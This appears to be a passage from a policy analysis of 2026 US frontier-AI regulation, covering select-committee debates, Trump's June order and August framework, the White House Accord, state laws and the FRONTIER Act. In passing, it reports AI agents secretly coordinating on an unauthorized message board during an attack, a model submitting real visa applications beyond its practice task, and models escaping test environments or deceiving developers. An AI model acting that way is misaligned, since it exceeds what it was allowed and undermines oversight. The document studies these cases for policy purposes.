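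A committee might be able to do both, which makes the question of whether to create one more contentious. Several Democrats want a single committee to handle AI policy. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the Senate's leaders for a select committee on 9 September, and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico did the same on 24 September. Luján cited the July incidents and British government tests in which frontier models took actions nobody had approved (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He also cautioned Congress against assuming that every prediction about AI will come true. In the House, Lieu and Bill Foster of Illinois discussed a select committee with the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries.

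The idea then became part of the contest to lead Senate Democrats. John Hickenlooper of Colorado withheld his support from both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, and asked each for a plan to regulate AI. Hickenlooper wanted a select committee of senators only, while Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. Van Hollen also promised to pursue basic safety legislation, including mandatory independent evaluations, in his first 100 days, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026).

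As majority leader in 2023, Schumer held nine private forums with technology executives and other experts, which led to a report the next year but no major law. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the lack of a law partly on the secrecy, which they say left the press and public knowing too little to see why Congress should act. Hickenlooper was gentler, telling AP that there was "a perception that we haven't done anything" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December, and he has not said whether he supports a new committee.

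Incoming committee chairs have the most to lose from a select panel. Some in the House have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea either. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk next year.

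Luján and Van Hollen both tried to reassure the chairs of existing committees that a new one would complement theirs and leave their powers alone. That makes the new committee easier to create but less useful, because if it can hold hearings but not advance a bill, it would still have to persuade the same chairs to hold a vote. As of 4 December, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive appeared at two tense hearings about Chinese espionage and chips, lawmakers still had not decided whether to create a Senate committee, AP reported.

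## The case for voluntary commitments and no licensing

The White House wants AI companies to test their models, hire auditors and warn officials about dangerous abilities, but it does not want them to need permission to release a model. Its allies David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta lobbied against even a voluntary order in May 2026. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also opposes licensing and accuses the administration of introducing it under another name.

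### The argument against licensing

Licensing makes developers wait for approval before they release a model. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some administration officials had at one point compared their plans to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application. On that schedule, a review of Claude Mythos Preview starting in April 2026 would still be running in December, and Anthropic already had a newer model, Mythos 5, by June. The wait would also have hurt defenders. The banks that used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems could not have started until the review ended, unless the law allowed them early access.

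This is a good argument against a slow review, but Congress could limit the review to 30 days and let the company go ahead if officials missed the deadline.

Opponents of licensing also think it favors the companies that already lead. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that when a very large company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The paperwork, lawyers and tests for a license cost about the same for a company with fifty employees as for one with five thousand, so they can be a minor expense for the larger company while keeping smaller rivals out. This gave opponents reason to be suspicious when OpenAI's chief executive asked senators to require licenses in 2023. The usual answer is to exempt small developers,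 which protects startups but also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

Opponents of licensing also worry that the government would fix its standards before anyone knows what to test for. In 2023, Altman's example of a licensing test was whether a model could copy itself and escape. The trouble in July 2026 came from agents that secretly coordinated with one another, which a test written in 2023 would probably have missed. An agency could update its tests more easily than Congress could amend a statute, but companies would then depend on whatever the agency decided that year, which opponents dislike at least as much as fixed standards.

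Finally, they see the American lead as protection. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that being first "will better enable us to address those risks", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Mythos is probably the best example. Because an American company had the model first, American banks had some time to repair their software before a foreign government had anything similar. This counts against licensing only if a license would make the country lose its lead, which depends largely on how close China is.

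### The May draft and the June order

In late May, Trump was about to sign an order on frontier models, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony. He called off the signing after Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk campaigned against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", a nickname for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the US lead over China. As Lennett noted, the draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing, so the three men were objecting to a request that companies could have refused.

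Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was that developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, rather than the draft's 90. Mondaq called this a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

Under the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency first develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. They also set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, and the director of the NSA decides. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners"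 that will get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, and that release may come well before the public one. Anthropic had given Mythos to a small group of companies in much the same way in April. Mondaq noted that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The order also has no step at which officials can object to a release, even if the tests go badly.

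The threshold concerns only cyberattacks. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even though the 2023 commitments covered biological dangers. The narrow scope fits an order prompted by Mythos. Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He told the cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

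Under the licensing clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot use the order as the legal basis for a license, but they keep their powers under other laws. They used one of those powers that same month to impose the export controls on Anthropic's models.

### The August framework

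Trump gave officials 60 days, until the start of August, to write the framework that companies would join. A White House official confirmed that they had finished it in time for a meeting with the industry on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* instead described the document discussed there as the current draft. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, and later reports also listed Google.

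It is hard to establish who joined. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House did not announce any agreements afterwards. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

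Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from unnamed sources, who told reporters that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from different agencies will examine it. During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's employees have only limited use of it. The limit on employees is stricter than one might expect from a voluntary scheme, and it is relevant to the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model. However, it would apply only during the review, when the model is almost finished.

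Officials appear to have left open-weight models out. An American company that publishes its weights therefore faces less scrutiny, though some developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The framework also doesn't cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their weights, though these companies were very unlikely to have volunteered for an NSA review anyway.

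Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to some results. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said later that month that it had given officials early access to a cyber model. Both cases predate the framework, and no law required either company to cooperate. But both companies had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Mondaq had warned in June that participation might be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds.

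Thierer thinks this makes the framework a "de facto licensing regime" that could turn out more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. He had argued in June that such open-ended orders give officials ways to control much more than a model's security, possibly including its content. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had a different objection, writing that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology.

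On 9 September, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants enforceable federal rules. The other signers included Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and two groups that seldom agree with it on regulation, R Street and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The signers accepted that officials might need to keep some parts secret, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies capture their regulator and entrench their models.

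The objection that licensing favors incumbents seems at least as strong against this voluntary scheme. A startup can read a licensing statute and challenge a refusal in court, but it cannot prepare for a test that officials have shown only to its larger competitors. The administration has a plausible reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could train a model to pass them, but that does not justify withholding the list of participants or the rules for choosing partners.

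### The Accord of 29 September

By the end of September, after the summer's incidents, the administration wanted promises about more than hacking tests. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that commits the companies to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text:

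- Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and includes making sure that models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
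- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Listed companies organize their financial reporting in a similar way, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Each layer checks the one below because employees may hide bad news from executives, and executives may hide it from the board. Under this system, the first layer should have noticed that agents in the Hugging Face attack were communicating on an unauthorized message board. If it did not, the internal team should have found the gap in the monitoring before an outside investigator did.

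Congress, however, made much of the financial version compulsory in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose outside auditor had approved its accounts. Congress also created a body to inspect the auditors. Under the Accord, each company picks its own auditor, and there is no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. The number of firms competent to do the work is a separate problem. None of the four layers includes reporting the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

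The Accord still improves on the commitments of 2023, which had no auditors and no board committees to check that companies kept their promises. Zuckerberg wrote that the controls and audits should give people more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended. But the Accord has only six signatories, fewer than in 2023, and Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed then, are not among them.

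Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Each company will mostly police itself, although they did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among AI companies to "pace" development. It also notes that the signatories said it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law, so neither the companies nor the president has ruled out legislation.

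### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Clayton's task force has to make these promises work. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance is a member. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

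The group held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the group's 120 days from that meeting, which would make its report due on 12 February 2027 rather than at the start of the month. Officials can extend the group's term or hand its work to an agency.

Under the charter, the task force will leave the main job of managing risk to the industry, according to officials cited by the *Wall Street Journal*, as reported by Hindustan Times. It will review how companies now report hacks and breaches, and recommend how the government can respond better with its existing powers. The final report must cover risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, but also the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence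 Force'*.

At its first meeting, the group commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on cyberattacks, biological dangers and control of models, but proposed no laws or rules. Sacks co-chairs the council, so a prominent opponent of regulation will probably help describe the risks. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will lead a working group on the Accord. Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

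On 3 December, members of the task force met the six signatories and set dates, CNA (2026) reported, citing a White House statement. SpaceX attended in place of its subsidiary xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will implement its controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

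These dates make the Accord easier to check, since it should be clear whether a company has an auditor on December 31. The order is a little odd, though, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and the board committees may have to review compliance with standards that are only days old. A company could meet every deadline without changing how it runs its tests. Still, Clayton should know which companies kept to the schedule before he writes his report.

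### If a company declines or defaults

These arrangements do not legally bind a company that refuses to join, or one that joins and then breaks its promises. If one of the six has no auditor by the end of December, it will have broken no law, even though Trump calls the Accord "morally binding". Senator Bernie Sanders said for this reason that the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, a centrist Democrat, questioned whether the task force would produce real protections or only good publicity. Past commitments partly support their criticism, since researchers found public evidence for only about half of what companies promised the Biden White House in 2023.

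The signatories reply that they have their own reasons to keep the promises. They wrote that the controls are critical to a safe future "regardless of whether this is required of companies". This argument has some merit, because a company whose agents break into another business can lose customers and face lawsuits. But OpenAI had those incentives in July too, and still took about a week to learn what its models had done.

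Administration officials also say they are watching the companies. The leaders of the task force warned companies in October that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". Clayton told an interviewer that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", MeriTalk reported. He said officials had told Anthropic to help the organizations its agents had affected and to prevent a recurrence. He has also cited risk management at the Federal Reserve and at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, as models for AI. Both agencies can punish firms that break their rules, so the comparison supports his critics more than it supports him.

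The government has some power over companies that ignore it. In his June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and the FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers, which might include promising an audit that never happens. The export controls on Anthropic's models show that officials can act much faster than that. But if companies cooperate because of such controls, the voluntary system depends on a power that officials can use without publishing a standard for the model to meet. In that case, Thierer's complaint about arbitrary control looks fair, and a license with public criteria might be more predictable for companies.

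As part of its charter, Clayton's own group is considering whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government, which would be a step away from voluntary commitments. Clayton raised that possibility after the visa applications, but insisted that the government should not hold developers back.

Someone who accepts every argument against licensing could still support such a duty. A company that must report a break-in does not have to delay a release, a small developer with no incidents has almost nothing to file, and nobody has to decide in advance which abilities are dangerous. The arguments against licensing are therefore much weaker as arguments for keeping everything voluntary. The administration may find the duty harder to impose than to recommend, because it would need a basis in existing law, as Biden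 had in the Defense Production Act. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who is sponsoring a bill to put oversight of frontier models under a civilian agency, told CNN that the task force lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

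## The case for published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits

Many legislators, think tanks and even AI companies want the law to go further than the reporting duty that Clayton's task force is considering. A leading developer would also have to publish its plan for managing the worst risks and let outsiders check whether it follows the plan. Officials would not approve models before release or tell companies how to build them.

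### The argument for disclosure

The developer of a frontier model knows how the model did in safety tests, how well the company guards the weights and what went wrong last month. Everyone else mostly relies on what the company chooses to disclose. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. A company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was that month, might have preferred to keep quiet. Hoefer thinks AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the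 same factual record.

Each of the three duties makes the others more useful. A company might promise in its plan to keep models off the open internet during hacking tests. An auditor can then check whether staff did so, and officials can learn from an incident report if a model reached the internet anyway. The auditor would have little to check the company against without a plan, and a plan that doesn't work could look fine for years if incidents went unreported.

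American securities law has relied on disclosure since 1933. A company can sell shares in a bad business if it describes the business honestly, and investors who read the description can decline to buy. A hospital attacked using an AI model has no such choice, so disclosure by AI developers protects it only if officials, courts or customers act on what they learn.

Anthropic endorsed California's disclosure law in September 2025. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington reached agreement. It also worried that, without a legal duty, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. OpenAI came to support mandatory rules less directly. By June 2026 it had a blueprint for a federal framework with outside audits and comparable reports on models, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national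 regulation. Both companies have an interest in rules that resemble their existing practices. OpenAI's president has also funded a super PAC that wants light regulation, so it is hard to tell how strict a law the company would accept.

Still, the agreement is unusually broad. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He expected Congress to be able to move quickly on them.

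### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and outside assessment. Wiener included much of this advice in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026.

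SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

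California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, and the law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. An earlier version required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, including the $500 million test. The act has a stricter reporting deadline than SB 53, requiring large developers to report an incident to the state within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

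Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in spring 2026, shortly before the first federal draft appeared. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the strictest bills had failed and that those that became law mostly mirrored what the industry already did. Such laws change little at first. Their main value is that they make voluntary commitments binding, so a company that later quietly abandons its published safety plan is breaking the law.

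### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Obernolte studied AI in graduate school and made a fortune in video games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

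The draft required large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have full access to the company's records, staff and systems. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the plans also had to cover models used only internally, including the risk that one might get around human oversight. Developers had to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in an emergency, as in California.

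The rest of the draft covered topics from AI in classrooms to fraud. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists several bipartisan bills that the sponsors folded into the draft, including one to give CAISI a basis in law. A bill that broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors divided it into 11 bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved those assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported.

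The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan and four others. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days before the bill was introduced. One sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Another, Scott Peters of California, wanted uniform standards to replace a "fifty-state patchwork", the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte reported.

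The FRONTIER Act kept some of the draft's figures and changed others:

| | Draft of 4 June | FRONTIER Act of 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Unchanged |
| Maximum fine for breaking the reporting and audit rules | $1 million per violation per day | Unchanged |
| Developers with heavier duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending |
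| Outside checks | Every six months | Every year for large developers, plus a second check at least every six months for very large ones |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency deadline | 24 hours | Unchanged |
| Money for CAISI | $300 million over three years | None |
| Whistleblower protections | Included | Omitted |

The July bill's audit and transparency rules also appear to be permanent. Those in the draft would have expired after three years, while the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no expiry date for the new ones.

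### What the July bill requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires every company that trains a frontier model to publish a report when it releases a new model and to report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety plan that explains how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release or to use internally. Every three months, they must send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. A new under secretary for AI security would be in charge and would set minimum requirements for the plans, so a company could not satisfy the law with a plan that commits it to almost nothing.

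Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets or security details but must justify doing so.

This audit checks only whether the company followed its own plan. Very large developers must therefore also hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private auditor, to judge whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The organization sends its report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company cannot soften a draft before officials see it. The company then has 14 days to explain in writing how it will fix any problems, and the organization has another seven to say whether it considers those fixes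 adequate.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange test for an auditor to apply. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, and a company could plausibly claim that the model's benefits are many times larger. Most people living near the likely damage would probably want a stricter standard. The bill requires auditors to consider the size and probability of the risk, but it does not explain how to weigh deaths against productivity gains.

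Under the bill, Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules, and large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their plans. Very large developers would not need a verification organization until a year after Commerce licensed one with room for clients. If Congress passed the bill at the end of 2026 and Commerce took the full 180 days, the outside assessments would start in the middle of 2028 at the earliest.

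### Trahan's revision

After the election, Trahan reworked the bill and released a summary of her changes on 19 November. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her revision would leave stricter state laws in place and add corrective orders and an Office of AI Security.

The November additions would also require companies to report near misses as well as actual incidents. If their AI systems did much of the work of building the next models, a process known as recursive self-improvement, companies would have to disclose this and have it audited. The July bill covers companies' internal use of their models but does not single out their use in building new ones. It already counts some deception of developers as a critical safety incident, although people sometimes list deception among the November additions.

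Trahan had not released the revised text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the separate bills might come together for a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

### If a model enters another company's system

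Suppose a very large developer is testing an unreleased frontier model. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its staff discover that the model has left the test environment and copied customer records from another company's server. Nobody is hurt, and repairs will cost a few million dollars.

Under SB 53, the developer probably has no incident to report. The law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage is far from catastrophic. The main exception is for a model that deceives its developer to get around the company's controls. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. If the model had forged its logs and the forgery met these conditions, the developer would have 15 days after discovering the incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. Otherwise, the state might learn of the break-in only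 from the developer's regular summary of internal risks, if at all.

The June draft would have given the developer the same 15 days for a reportable incident, but with CAISI in charge of oversight.

The July bill is considerably stricter. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and has no exception for testing. The developer's report must reach the under secretary within 72 hours of when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. It has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. State attorneys general who have asked for such reports can receive it too. If the incident put hospital patients in imminent danger, for example, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

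The developer might still argue that it never lost control, a term the bill does not define. It could claim that a model told to practice hacking merely picked the wrong target. Trahan's revision would make this argument less useful if the break-in counted as a near miss, but that depends on wording she has not released.

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act might not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, even though Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only for systems they offer to others. Broadband Breakfast noted that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

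Nathaniel Moran, who also sponsors Lieu's bill, had earlier introduced a narrower bill that covers attempts to evade human oversight. Companies would have seven days to report them to Commerce, which would have to inform congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill would apply only to models that Commerce had already designated as having dangerous capabilities.

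Neither SB 53 nor the reporting section of the July bill requires the developer to tell the company whose records the model copied. Under both, the reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done to Hugging Face, so a report 72 hours later would have arrived around ten days after the attack. An audit might have found the gap in monitoring sooner, which is a reasonable argument for requiring audits as well as incident reports.

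### Too weak or too costly

Safety groups disliked the June draft mostly because it would have displaced state laws, but they viewed the July bill more favorably. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted changes, according to Capitol Releases. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, also supports the bill and points out that even small frontier developers would have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

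The bill's lack of whistleblower protection is harder to defend. Employees could confidentially report critical safety incidents to Commerce, as any member of the public can, so Americans for Responsible Innovation wasn't quite right to complain that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, more accurately points out that an employee who did so could lose their job. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, which may explain the omission. But incident reports depend on companies admitting their own failures, and employees are often the only people who could expose a company that didn't.

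After the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. As introduced, the bill requires developers to report a model's escape but sets no specific standard for the test environment meant to contain it.

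Other critics worry about the burden on companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups opposed the June draft, as did labor and civil society groups. Ted Cruz had already blamed Biden's order for inspiring state audits and certifications that he considered ruinous for startups. The July bill mostly addresses that complaint, because its large tier covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and its very large tier only those that have spent at least $10 billion. Even if a year's audits and assessments cost $10 million, which is a guess, that would be 0.3% of average annual AI development spending for a company that just qualified for the very large tier.

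The fines could hurt more. Relative to revenue, they are heaviest for the smallest company in the tier. A company that barely qualifies as very large, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, and the maximum fine for one violation would be more than a fifth of that. For a company with ten times the revenue, the same fine would be about 2% of a day's revenue.

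A more serious objection is that companies might pay for audits that reveal little. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint in June and warned that its audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist. It thought the blueprint had compressed several years of work into single sentences. The July bill partly addresses this by delaying the assessments until a licensed organization can do them. But the yearly audits would start on a fixed date, whether or not anyone had worked out how to do them well.

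If a verification organization finds a company's safeguards inadequate and recommends repairs, the July bill requires the company to explain what it intends to do and lets the public read a summary of the criticism. Commerce might write rules that force the company to make the repairs, but the bill does not clearly require this, and the power to suspend or restrict a model applies only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verification organizations, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to let government push companies to close such gaps earlier.

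## The case for giving government the power to stop a model

### Why disclosure may not be enough

If a licensed auditor concluded that a company's newest model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus and that its safeguards were poor, the company could usually still release it under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. People who want government to have the power to stop a model argue that disclosure requirements do nothing about a danger the company has already disclosed.

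Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all have regulators that can say no. Boeing's 737 MAX was subject to four different powers, which people in Washington often lump together as "licensing". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the plane in 2017. After one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the agency ordered airlines to correct their flight manuals. After a second crashed in Ethiopia the following March, it grounded the fleet for 20 months. Boeing was also liable, and paid billions of dollars to families, airlines and the government.

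The example also shows how a regulator can fail. The FAA left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, missed the flaw when it approved the plane, and issued a corrective order that did not prevent the second crash. By the time it grounded the plane, 346 people had died and most other countries had already acted. The case suggests that a regulator needs more than one power, because the first one it uses may fail.

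### Approval before release

In September 2023, four months after Sam Altman asked senators to require licenses, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework, which Congress never enacted. An independent body would have licensed developers of the most capable general-purpose models, with the power to audit them. Developers would have had to test models before release and report harmful incidents.

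Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 was weaker, because it required developers to take part in testing before deploying a model but did not require the model to pass. It gave the Department of Energy 90 days to start evaluating models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests, some of them classified, would look for loss of control, "scheming behavior" and threats to critical infrastructure, among other dangers. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill a year later.

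OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law has a similar gap. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block its release, and the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore warned that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

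Senate negotiators discussed a stronger measure in September 2026, in talks involving Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators also wanted government to have the power to block the release of models it considered unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable care and send government auditors to test a company's products.

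The draft would not require a license, so a company could release its model unless officials blocked it. Under a licensing system, the company would have to wait for approval. The difference matters most when the agency is short of staff, because licensing then delays safe models, while a power to block lets dangerous ones be released.

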